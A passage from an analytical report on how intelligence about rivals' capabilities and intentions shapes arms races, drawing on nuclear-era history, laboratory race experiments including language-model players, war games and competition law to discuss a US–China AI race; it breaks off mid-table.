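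- Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the spring of 1945, when Alsos had seized the German scientists and their materials.

Earlier evidence had been suggestive at best. During the first Alsos mission, two Italian physicists guessed that Germany would need at least ten years to build a bomb, but the Nuclear Museum notes that neither had worked for the Germans. Groves also set a much higher standard for reassuring evidence than Compton had set for alarming evidence. Because a German bomb would have been so terrible, almost any remaining doubt could justify carrying on.

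The Manhattan Project continued even after it became clear that Germany was not building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, was the only scientist who left for that reason. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled that many of his colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany. The reason they gave most often for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the project's director, say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. According to the CERN Courier, many of the scientists had begun to fear an arms race after the war.

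In the worked example, a cautious player accelerates only because it expects its rival to, so it should slow down on learning that the rival has stopped. The United States did not slow the Manhattan Project when it learned that Germany had stopped, because by then it had other reasons to continue. In the models, a player's payoffs are fixed, but the race had created new uses for the bomb and new people with an interest in finishing it. The United States had also already built the factories when the news came.

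Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about Germany helps explain why the Manhattan Project put speed before safety. Their example is the physicist Edward Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was improbable, but Teller and others worried about it until the first test. The timing does not fit this explanation well, because Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the test took place in July, when a German bomb was no longer a reason to hurry.

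Emery-Xu and colleagues also quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. But Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, and Germany did not make its decision about the bomb until 1942, so even the best spy could not have reported that decision to him before he wrote.

German scientists believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima, according to *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995). Had they known how far behind they were, they might have pressed for a larger programme. This somewhat supports the idea that ignorance of a rival's capabilities can keep a race from speeding up.

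### Stolen designs

The Soviet Union, unlike Germany, had spies inside the Manhattan Project. They passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. Having two sources reassured Soviet leaders that the design was not an American trick. They copied it for their first bomb, which they tested in August 1949. The Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb within a few years without spying.

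In the models, a player uses intelligence about capabilities to learn how far ahead its rival is. Nuclear espionage also advanced the spying country's own weapons program. It therefore made the race closer, which is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model if both sides know it. The United States did not know how close the race had become. Two months before the Soviet test, the CIA had named mid-1953 as the most probable date for one. President Truman responded to the surprise by ordering work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

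American counterintelligence suspected the wrong man, Rotblat, while nobody at Los Alamos had noticed the actual spies, Fuchs and Hall. When Rotblat asked to leave, the laboratory's intelligence chief produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could disprove much of it by checking the dates, and the chief conceded that the dossier was worthless.

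### The missile gap

In the 1950s, the United States twice believed that it was falling behind the Soviet Union in intercontinental weapons. The first scare began with a Soviet air display in 1955. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets apparently staged the display by flying the same 10 bombers past the stand more than once. Observers thought they had seen at least 20, and analysts could infer from this a fleet of up to 40.

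The second scare was about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete, but the boast had the opposite effect. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* describes press reports that the Soviets had hundreds of ICBM launchers ready for use and the United States had none. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

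American agencies disagreed widely about its size. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records their forecasts from the year before.

| Source of forecast | Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

In 1961, the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental ballistic missiles, while the United States had about 40. Even the lowest American forecast of the Soviet total was 12 times the actual number. The highest forecast came from the Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles.

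The United States had few well-placed spies in the Soviet Union, so it learned the truth mainly through technology. Bird (2013), in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, credits the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites. A CIA history (1975) credits two estimates scheduled for late 1959 with realistically forecasting when the Soviets would begin deploying working missiles, but the agencies still disagreed about how many there would be. A September 1961 document published by the State Department still described estimates ranging from "a few" launchers to 125, but judged that 50 to 100 was probably too high. That month, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a joint estimate by the American agencies, cut the figure to between 10 and 25.

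Better intelligence did not stop the build-up. The United States had over 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. The Soviets were building too, but they had only 105 to 120 working launchers in October 1963, according to a later estimate published by the State Department. That was well below every forecast from 1960.

Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the American build-up by the fear of being behind, which in their model leads a player to take more risks. This fits the years up to 1961 but cannot explain the next four, when American leaders knew that they were ahead. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, reportedly told Kennedy that he had asked for the smallest number of missiles Congress would accept. As with the Manhattan Project, programmes that began because of a mistaken belief continued without it.

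The United States also published what it had learned. In October 1961, McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. The speech exposed Khrushchev's bluff, and a year later he secretly placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba. Many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs, though he also wanted to protect Cuba. The models fit the behaviour of the laggard, which took a big risk once everyone knew it was behind, better than they fit the behaviour of the leader.

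Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the missile gap and three other cases. They count the space race as dangerous because it was close and public, and the spread of nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty as fairly safe because the gap was public but wide. South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear bombs, is their example of a private race with a small gap and little risk. Four hand-picked cases cannot test a theory. The South African case is also doubtful because the country had no close nuclear competitor, so it is hard to know what race its secrecy prevented.

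### Operation RYAN and Able Archer 83

The missile gap was a mistake about capabilities, and twenty years later the Soviet Union may have made a similar mistake about American intentions. In May 1981, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs of such an attack. They asked officers abroad to watch for lit windows at defence ministries late at night, unusual blood-donor drives and changes in officials' routines.

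Much of what the West knows about RYAN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Gordievsky said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming, but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation. The signs were also poor evidence, because a ministry's lights may be on for war planning, a budget deadline or cleaning.

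In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its commanders practised procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Soviets put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, a senior American air force intelligence officer, noticed the activity and advised against raising the American alert level. The exercise ended as planned.

Officials and historians still disagree about how dangerous this was. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not truly feared an imminent attack. A 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, concluded that the fear might well have been real, and called Perroots's decision fortunate but ill-informed. Nate Jones also takes the danger seriously in *Able Archer 83* (2016). In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles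 used East European archives to argue that RYAN was nowhere near operational in 1983 and that the Soviet bloc watched the exercise calmly. Historians have seen too few of Moscow's own records to settle the question.

If the danger was real, RYAN supports the warning that reports biased towards alarm can bring two cautious players close to disaster. If Miles is right, it shows that an intelligence service can collect alarming reports without its government acting on them.

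The American side offers a clearer lesson. After hearing about Soviet fears, President Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them nobody intended one. In January 1984, he gave a more conciliatory speech. His officials had already been planning a softer line, so the reports were at most one cause of the change in tone. Still, learning that the Soviets' hostile behaviour might come from fear made Reagan more willing to reassure them. The models predict the same effect when distrust is driving a race.

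### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Learning that a rival has been racing in secret should have the opposite effect. In 1972, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons but provides for no inspections. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly developed new ones. The whole Soviet programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, some of them in closed cities. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that most maps did not show these cities.

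In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but some Western scientists found the official story plausible. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin of Russia admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that year to let each other's experts visit suspected sites, but the visits soon stopped because the three countries could not agree on access to military laboratories.

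In this case, a government broke a promise for almost two decades while its rivals largely kept theirs. Even an accident that killed dozens of people could still be explained innocently. The case is strong evidence that little can be learned from promises without inspection.

The Western response fits the models less well. A cautious player in the worked example accelerates when it discovers that its rival is racing, but neither the United States nor Britain restarted its biological weapons programme after Pasechnik's revelations. Both already had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones, so they had little to gain from keeping up. They could hold back against a rival they knew was cheating, just as a player in the worked example holds back if it fears disaster enough.

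Soviet scientists believed that the United States was cheating too. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, one reason they gave for putting performance before safety was that the United States might catch up. The United States had openly given up its biological weapons, but it could not prove that it was not hiding others. It may even have encouraged the suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that double agents had fed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological programme. It is uncertain whether these reports influenced Soviet decisions. If they did, an operation meant to mislead Moscow about American capabilities also convinced it that American promises were worthless.

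### How leaders and intelligence services judge intentions

Governments may also interpret the same evidence differently. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), studied how British officials judged Nazi Germany before the Second World War and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She compared the reasons leaders gave for their views with the reasons in intelligence reports.

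Leaders relied heavily on personal impressions, especially from private meetings, and on evidence that fitted what they already believed. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, believed he would keep his word. Reagan came to trust the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev partly through their meetings, and his impression was much more accurate. Intelligence services paid more attention to military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to measure. In the 1980s, American analysts still inferred Soviet aims largely from the size of the Soviet arsenal while Reagan was changing his mind.

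Yarhi-Milo found that costly signals often had less influence than theories about them imply. In those theories, every observer draws the same conclusion from the same costly act, but people who already distrusted the other side explained such acts away. A Chinese decision to delay a powerful AI system might therefore persuade an American president who had met China's leader, but not an agency that was counting Chinese chips.

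The worked example assumes that each government has one belief about its rival. Yarhi-Milo's cases suggest that a government often has at least two, and that better data about capabilities may only strengthen the agency's belief. Three episodes, all involving Britain or the United States, are too few to generalise from with much confidence. But they provide direct evidence of how officials judge intentions, while the German bomb and the missile gap provide only indirect evidence.

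### An AI race in the laboratory

Unlike historical cases, experiments can be repeated with different risks. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), and 340 completed the task. Each person played a technology company racing against one other participant.

1. In each round, both players choose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moves a player forward by 1 step, and unsafe development by 1.5.
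2. An unsafe choice also earns more in that round: 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.
3. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
4. The player in front at the end wins 100, and tied players share it.
5. A winner, or a player who ties, may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

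The table gives a player's expected payoff under these rules if both players simply make the same choice in every round.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

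When the maximum risk is 10%, unsafe development is the best choice whatever the rival does. When it is 60% or 90%, the best choice is to match the rival, as it is for a cautious type. To choose safety, a player must be about 68% confident that the rival will play safe if the maximum risk is 60%, but only 3% confident if it is 90%, so safe play should be much more common at the higher risk.

Before collecting data, the experimenters predicted more safe choices at a 90% maximum than at a 60% maximum, but they found no difference. People chose unsafe somewhat more often at 10%, in a group that the experimenters added later. A strict version of their theoretical model gives 98% unsafe choices at a 60% maximum and 2% at 90%.

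One possible reason is that players could gain by taking only a little risk. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk of a setback, a player who chooses unsafe just once against a rival who never does so wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback. The expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, even the smallest lead wins the race, so players have a reason to cut a few corners even when the race is very dangerous.

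The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's choice in the previous round. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This supports the assumption that many people will choose safe only if their rival does. However, everyone could see each other's moves and progress, so this is evidence about how people respond to actions they observe.

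The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 otherwise). In a simpler analysis of the overall effect of position, the players in front were if anything slightly more likely to choose unsafe, perhaps because unsafe choices had put them there. The experimenters had not planned any of these analyses in advance. The data therefore only weakly support the prediction that players who are behind are more reckless.

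Before the race, each participant in the experiment chose between gambles, which measured their attitude to risk. This measure did not predict their choices in the race. Their first move was a slightly better predictor, so a rival would have learned more from watching one round than from seeing the test results. But the setback in this race harmed only the player who suffered it. A measure of how much people cared about a disaster that hurt everyone might have predicted more.

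### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same race to seven language models and compared 60 sequences of play from each, 420 in total, with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73% to 83% for three versions of Gemini.

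GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe about as often as people did on average, but the rival's last move was a much weaker predictor of its choices. When Pham and colleagues predicted each choice from five facts about the race, that move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 was 51%, close to that for people, although it chose unsafe far less often than they did. Claude Opus 5 responded mainly to the level of risk. It chose unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is closer to the theory than people's choices were.

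Instructions could greatly change these results. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive to some models, with descriptions ranging from cautious to bold about taking risks. The share of unsafe choices was between 50 and 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious one. An analyst using a language model to simulate a foreign government could therefore get almost any forecast by changing a sentence in the description.

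The models may not have understood the game either. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison. The results are best treated as evidence of how those models respond to a particular prompt, not of how governments would act.

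### Coordination when players are unsure of each other

No player in these races had to guess whether a rival preferred to race, unlike players in Yoder and Haynes's trust game, who cooperated less often than the theory implied.

Simon Gächter and Christian Thöni tested something similar to making types common knowledge in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation among Like-Minded People* (2005). Participants first decided how much to give to a common fund. Gächter and Thöni then grouped them with people who had given similar amounts, and told them so. Groups of generous people cooperated much more than groups formed at random. This is consistent with the worked example, where pairs of cautious players gain from learning each other's types. But the participants' types were revealed by an earlier choice with real money at stake, which is much better evidence than most governments have about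 each other.

People seem less sensitive to small gaps in shared knowledge than the theory suggests. In *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels had participants choose between a safe payoff and a risky action that paid only if enough others took it. In some sessions everyone saw the same information about the payoff, and in others each person got a slightly different private estimate. In theory, private estimates should rule out all but one equilibrium. Participants were only modestly more willing to take the risky action when they shared the same information. If governments behave like these participants, slightly different evidence about the danger of AI would not by itself make restraint impossible. However, the experiment did not test uncertainty about other people's motives.

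### War games with spies and secret projects

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, gives players many more options than these experiments do. Four teams usually represent the United States, China and two technology companies. In each turn, they choose policies and research projects, and they can keep either secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so.

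Spying was widespread, mostly through hacking. For teams that pursued secret research, winning often depended on whether they could break into a rival's systems or protect their own. Players also deceived each other in most games. For example, a company might sign a treaty against advancing AI before safety research was complete, then secretly advance it anyway. Companies often stressed safety when they spoke to governments but neglected it in their own research. This matches the concern that a racing player will pretend to be cautious whenever it gives up little by doing so.

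In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. It sometimes learned of the leader's progress from public research and sometimes from spying. Most of the race models leave out attacks, so a side that learns it is far behind can only speed up, slow down or carry on. If it can also attack, revealing a large lead may be much more dangerous than those models imply.

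The games also cast doubt on the assumption that only one player finishes the race. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. The facilitator then rolled dice to decide whether each system was safe, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending, even if the leading team had been careful.

All this evidence comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and helped write the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules also encouraged some of the behaviour they describe. Every team had a score for "cyber power" and an option to act in secret, and the designers deliberately let companies race ahead unless governments stepped in. The games show what informed people think of doing when they can spy, cheat and attack, but not how often a real government would do these things.

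## Should governments or developers gather this intelligence?

Teams in Intelligence Rising spied on each other freely, partly because the rules gave them the means. A real government or developer first has to decide whether a particular piece of intelligence is worth having. Four questions help:

1. Which answer would change a decision?
2. How reliable would the report be?
3. Will the rival know that someone collected it?
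4. Can both sides come to share the knowledge?

### Asking before collecting

An official can answer the first question by writing down, before the operation, what the government would do after each possible report. In the worked example, a racing type would write the same response every time. A cautious type that is accelerating would change course only after good news, so intelligence about intentions can make the race safer. If it is holding back instead, it would change course only after bad news, and the intelligence can make the race more dangerous.

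Even an accurately reported remark is weak evidence of caution if a racing government would often say the same thing. Suppose a source reports that a senior Chinese official has privately promised to match an American slowdown. Officials of a cautious China might say this 90% of the time. Officials of a racing China might say it 60% of the time, because they would like the United States to slow down. If American analysts initially thought China was 40% likely to be cautious, the report would raise their estimate only to 50%. A remark that a cautious government would make 90% of the time and a racing government just 10% of the time would raise it to 86%.

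On the third question, it sometimes helps if the rival knows it is being watched. A rival that knows its data centres are visible has a reason to restrain what it does there, as China did in the earlier example where the United States could see its choice. But a rival that discovers spies in its leadership may feed them false evidence or take the spying as preparation for a race.

Governments usually cannot use intelligence from secret sources to build mutual confidence with a rival. If Washington told Beijing what it had learned from someone inside the Chinese leadership, it would expose the source. The two governments could share satellite photographs and the findings of joint inspectors without this problem.

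### What governments already collect

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended collecting and distributing intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects", meaning the most advanced ones. It assigned this work to the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Intelligence on projects mainly concerns capabilities, and the recommendation does not mention whether foreign governments would slow down for safety. The plan also committed the United States to winning a race for global dominance, so evidence of Chinese caution would not have changed any decision under that policy.

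In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), where researchers at the Center for a New American Security annotate the plan, Vivek Chilukuri comments that intelligence agencies look abroad and the Commerce Department looks at home, but they rarely combine their findings. A government in that position could know a great deal about Chinese projects without knowing who was ahead. The plan did call for regular comparisons of how widely each country's security services had adopted AI, which is different from how close anyone is to AGI.

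The House intelligence committee has since approved a bill that would give agencies more access to frontier AI models for collection and cyber operations, and strengthen their use of public sources, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026).

American agencies do make some judgements about intentions. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026), they concluded in their March 2026 threat assessment that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. This does not reveal China's type, because a cautious type in the worked example wants to win as much as a racing one. The Cipher Brief also quotes Carlos Perez, a security specialist, who warns that China has unreleased models that outsiders know little about, so the gap in capabilities may be smaller or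 larger than public comparisons suggest.

Public estimates can narrow some of that uncertainty. The research group Epoch AI studied a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia using satellite images, a model of how much power its cooling equipment can support, company disclosures, and what is known about the supply and efficiency of Huawei's chips. *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's computing capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI projects that capacity will reach the equivalent of about 141,000 in early 2028.

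These figures do well on the last two questions. Anyone can check them, China can make similar estimates of American sites, and each government can assume the other has seen both sets of estimates. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes using such images as one way to monitor future AI agreements. But the images and estimates show capabilities and not intentions.

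### Talks and the incident channel

Governments can also learn about intentions by talking to each other. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI. One American aim was to better understand how Chinese officials were planning, according to Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024). The meeting lasted seven hours and produced no concrete agreement.

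Two years later, the presidents revived the idea. China officially confirmed this in May, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI, which President Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. In November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his hope that the dialogue would prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems.

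Shared testing methods could lead to joint tests, which would give both governments the same evidence of how dangerous AI is. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the dialogue between the two countries should remain a modest exchange of technical practice rather than become an arms-control negotiation, and that it should exclude export controls. These limits might make the talks easier to sustain, but the talks would reveal little about whether either side would accept a slower pace of AI development.

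The incident channel could reveal more, because a racing government might refuse to give up information about an accident its rival would never have discovered. The channel could also keep a country from mistaking a rival's runaway system for a deliberate attack. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the September agreement, notes that the White House gave no starting date and left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would share. Until the two governments settle those terms, a lack of reports will reveal little, because neither can tell whether the other had anything it was supposed to report.

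Spoken agreements have a similar weakness. After the US and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent told an interviewer that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The two governments may therefore remember it differently, and neither can be sure what the other thinks it accepted.

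### When a report leads to an attack

A government that receives alarming intelligence might also attack its rival. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) studies how this possibility changes the value of intelligence.

One country can secretly build a nuclear bomb. Its enemy, the watcher, receives a report on whether it has done so, and both know how often such reports are right. The watcher then attacks or waits. A country without a bomb can prove it has none by opening its facilities, but some governments would lose so much face that they would rather suffer an attack. In one numerical example, 90% of governments are like this, and the rest lose only 0.015 in payoff by opening. The table lists the payoffs if the facilities stay closed, with the first country's before the watcher's.

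| First country's choice | Watcher attacks | Watcher waits |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a bomb | 0, 0.7 | 1, 0 |
| Does not build | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.15, 1 |

The watcher wants to attack only if there is a bomb. The paper's formulas give these results for three levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy of reports | Chance of a bomb | Chance of an attack | Chance of an attack when there is no bomb to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
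| 60% | 57% | 78% | 28% |
| 80% | 74% | 73% | 8% |
| 90% | 11% | 18% | 8% |

The last column gives the share of all cases that end in a mistaken attack.

When reports are 80% accurate, the first country gambles that the watcher will miss its bomb. The watcher expects this, so it does not trust reassuring reports. If the country has refused inspection, the watcher still thinks a bomb 53% likely after a report of no bomb, and it attacks 37.5% of the time. Some of these attacks hit countries that have built no bomb, even though the intelligence was correct. Jelnov and colleagues think the 2003 invasion of Iraq may have been such a case.

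Once accuracy passes about 86%, the watcher never attacks after a reassuring report, and the first country seldom builds because the watcher would probably find out. Both countries are better off. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that the watched country might gain by leaking accurate information to its enemy. But partial improvements can backfire, since raising accuracy from 60% to 80% makes a bomb more likely. Mistaken attacks are also no less common at 90% than at 80%, because many more countries are innocent.

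The danger remains when the watcher knows less about the other side's motives. A follow-up paper, *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018), models a watched country that may want to deter an attack or, if it has no bomb, to provoke one and win sympathy. In this model, the watcher still sometimes attacks a country even when its own intelligence has correctly found no bomb.

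Governments are unlikely to have 90% accurate reports on a rival's progress towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments could therefore disagree about which was stronger, and one might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

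Some strategists nevertheless want to make sabotage the basis of deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. To apply MAIM, a state has to recognise a bid for dominance, which takes intelligence about both capabilities and intentions.

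A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that such intelligence would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. There is no obvious stage of a project at which to strike, and without nuclear weapons neither country could hit the hundreds of targets involved. A country that expected an attack might also hurry to finish first.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) favors making attacks less useful. Frelinger and Mueller work for RAND, as does Philip Root, whose model is less encouraging. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium of a single round. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes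 makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes growing risks to both countries, such as loss of control.

In the worked example, sabotage can be a cautious player's best choice even if it isn't sure that its rival would accelerate. Suppose sabotage forces the rival back to the baseline pace, the player keeps to that pace too, and retaliation lowers the player's payoff by 3. The player then gets −3 for certain, which is better than either holding back or accelerating if it thinks the rival is less than 31% likely to show restraint.

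When 60% of players are cautious, such a player would hold back without intelligence and attack only after an alarming report. But if covert sabotage lowered its payoff by only 1, it would attack unless it was at least 79% sure that its rival would hold back. Without intelligence, it would then sabotage every rival, and only a reassuring report would stop it. The easier it is to attack without provoking retaliation, the more a peaceful country gains by letting others verify its restraint.

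Cyberattacks and other covert operations may come close to this second case, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Karl Mueller discusses this difficulty in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A false report that a rival was about to neutralise their nuclear weapons could prompt an attack even if no AI could do so.

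### What developers may lawfully learn

Developers have fewer ways to investigate each other than governments do. The main US federal trade-secret statutes, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, forbid a company to acquire a secret by theft, bribery or deception, or by persuading someone to break a duty of confidence. They allow a company to discover the same information independently or by reverse-engineering a product it obtained lawfully. A 2016 European Union directive makes a similar distinction.

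OpenAI can legally read Anthropic's papers and safety policies, and study its released models within their terms of use, but it cannot pay an Anthropic employee for the company's confidential plans. A plan for when to pause development might be a trade secret, because competitors could profit from knowing it. Hiring a rival's staff is lawful but risky. In 2018, Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million to settle a lawsuit over files that an engineer had allegedly taken before joining Uber.

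A developer could ask its rivals what they would do, but competition law makes such conversations legally risky. American and European law both restrict agreements between competitors that limit competition. Exchanging plans for future products or release dates can be evidence of such an agreement, and authorities usually worry more about exchanges of future plans than of old data. An agreement to delay new models would carry even more legal risk.

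Good motives are not a reliable defence against competition law charges. In 1978, an engineers' association argued before the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this argument, holding that competition law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required. That agreement held back technology that would have protected the public, whereas an AI slowdown would be meant to protect the public. Even so, developers that agreed on a common pace without government approval would be taking a serious legal risk.

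Even a public offer can cause legal trouble. In 2006, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a company that sold advertising inserts, after its chief executive described its terms for ending a price war on a call with investors. A developer's promise to slow down if named rivals do the same has a similar form, though a very different purpose.

Developers have safer options. Each can set its own safety policy and publish it. American law generally protects companies that jointly ask for new legislation, so developers could seek a common slowdown that way. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. In the same collection of essays, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware to distinguish military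 AI from civilian AI. Because its members would include governments, the cartel could change the law that would otherwise forbid it.

An independent body could also collect the companies' information and publish only totals or averages. American guidance for the health industry used to treat this as safe if the data were at least three months old, at least five companies contributed, and none supplied more than a quarter of any figure. The authorities withdrew that guidance in 2023. It would not have suited frontier AI well anyway, because a few companies dominate the field and each could guess a lot about the others from an average.

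### A third party that filters what it knows

An intermediary can do more than hide names. In the worked example, it can make a race safer than either silence or full disclosure by choosing what advice to give. Suppose 40% of players are cautious and a trusted third party knows every player's type. It follows a rule that everyone knows:

1. If both players are cautious, it privately advises each to keep to the baseline.
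2. If a cautious player faces a racing one, it advises the cautious player to keep to the baseline two times in three, chosen at random, and otherwise to accelerate.
3. It never gives its reasons.

Out of every 100 cautious players, 40 have a cautious rival, and the third party advises all 40 to hold back. The other 60 have a racing rival, and 40 of those 60 get the same advice. A player told to hold back can therefore be 50% sure that its rival will too, which just meets its threshold. A player told to accelerate knows that its rival is racing, so it also has reason to follow the advice.

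| What cautious players receive | Unsafe-win probability | Cautious type's payoff | Racing type's payoff |
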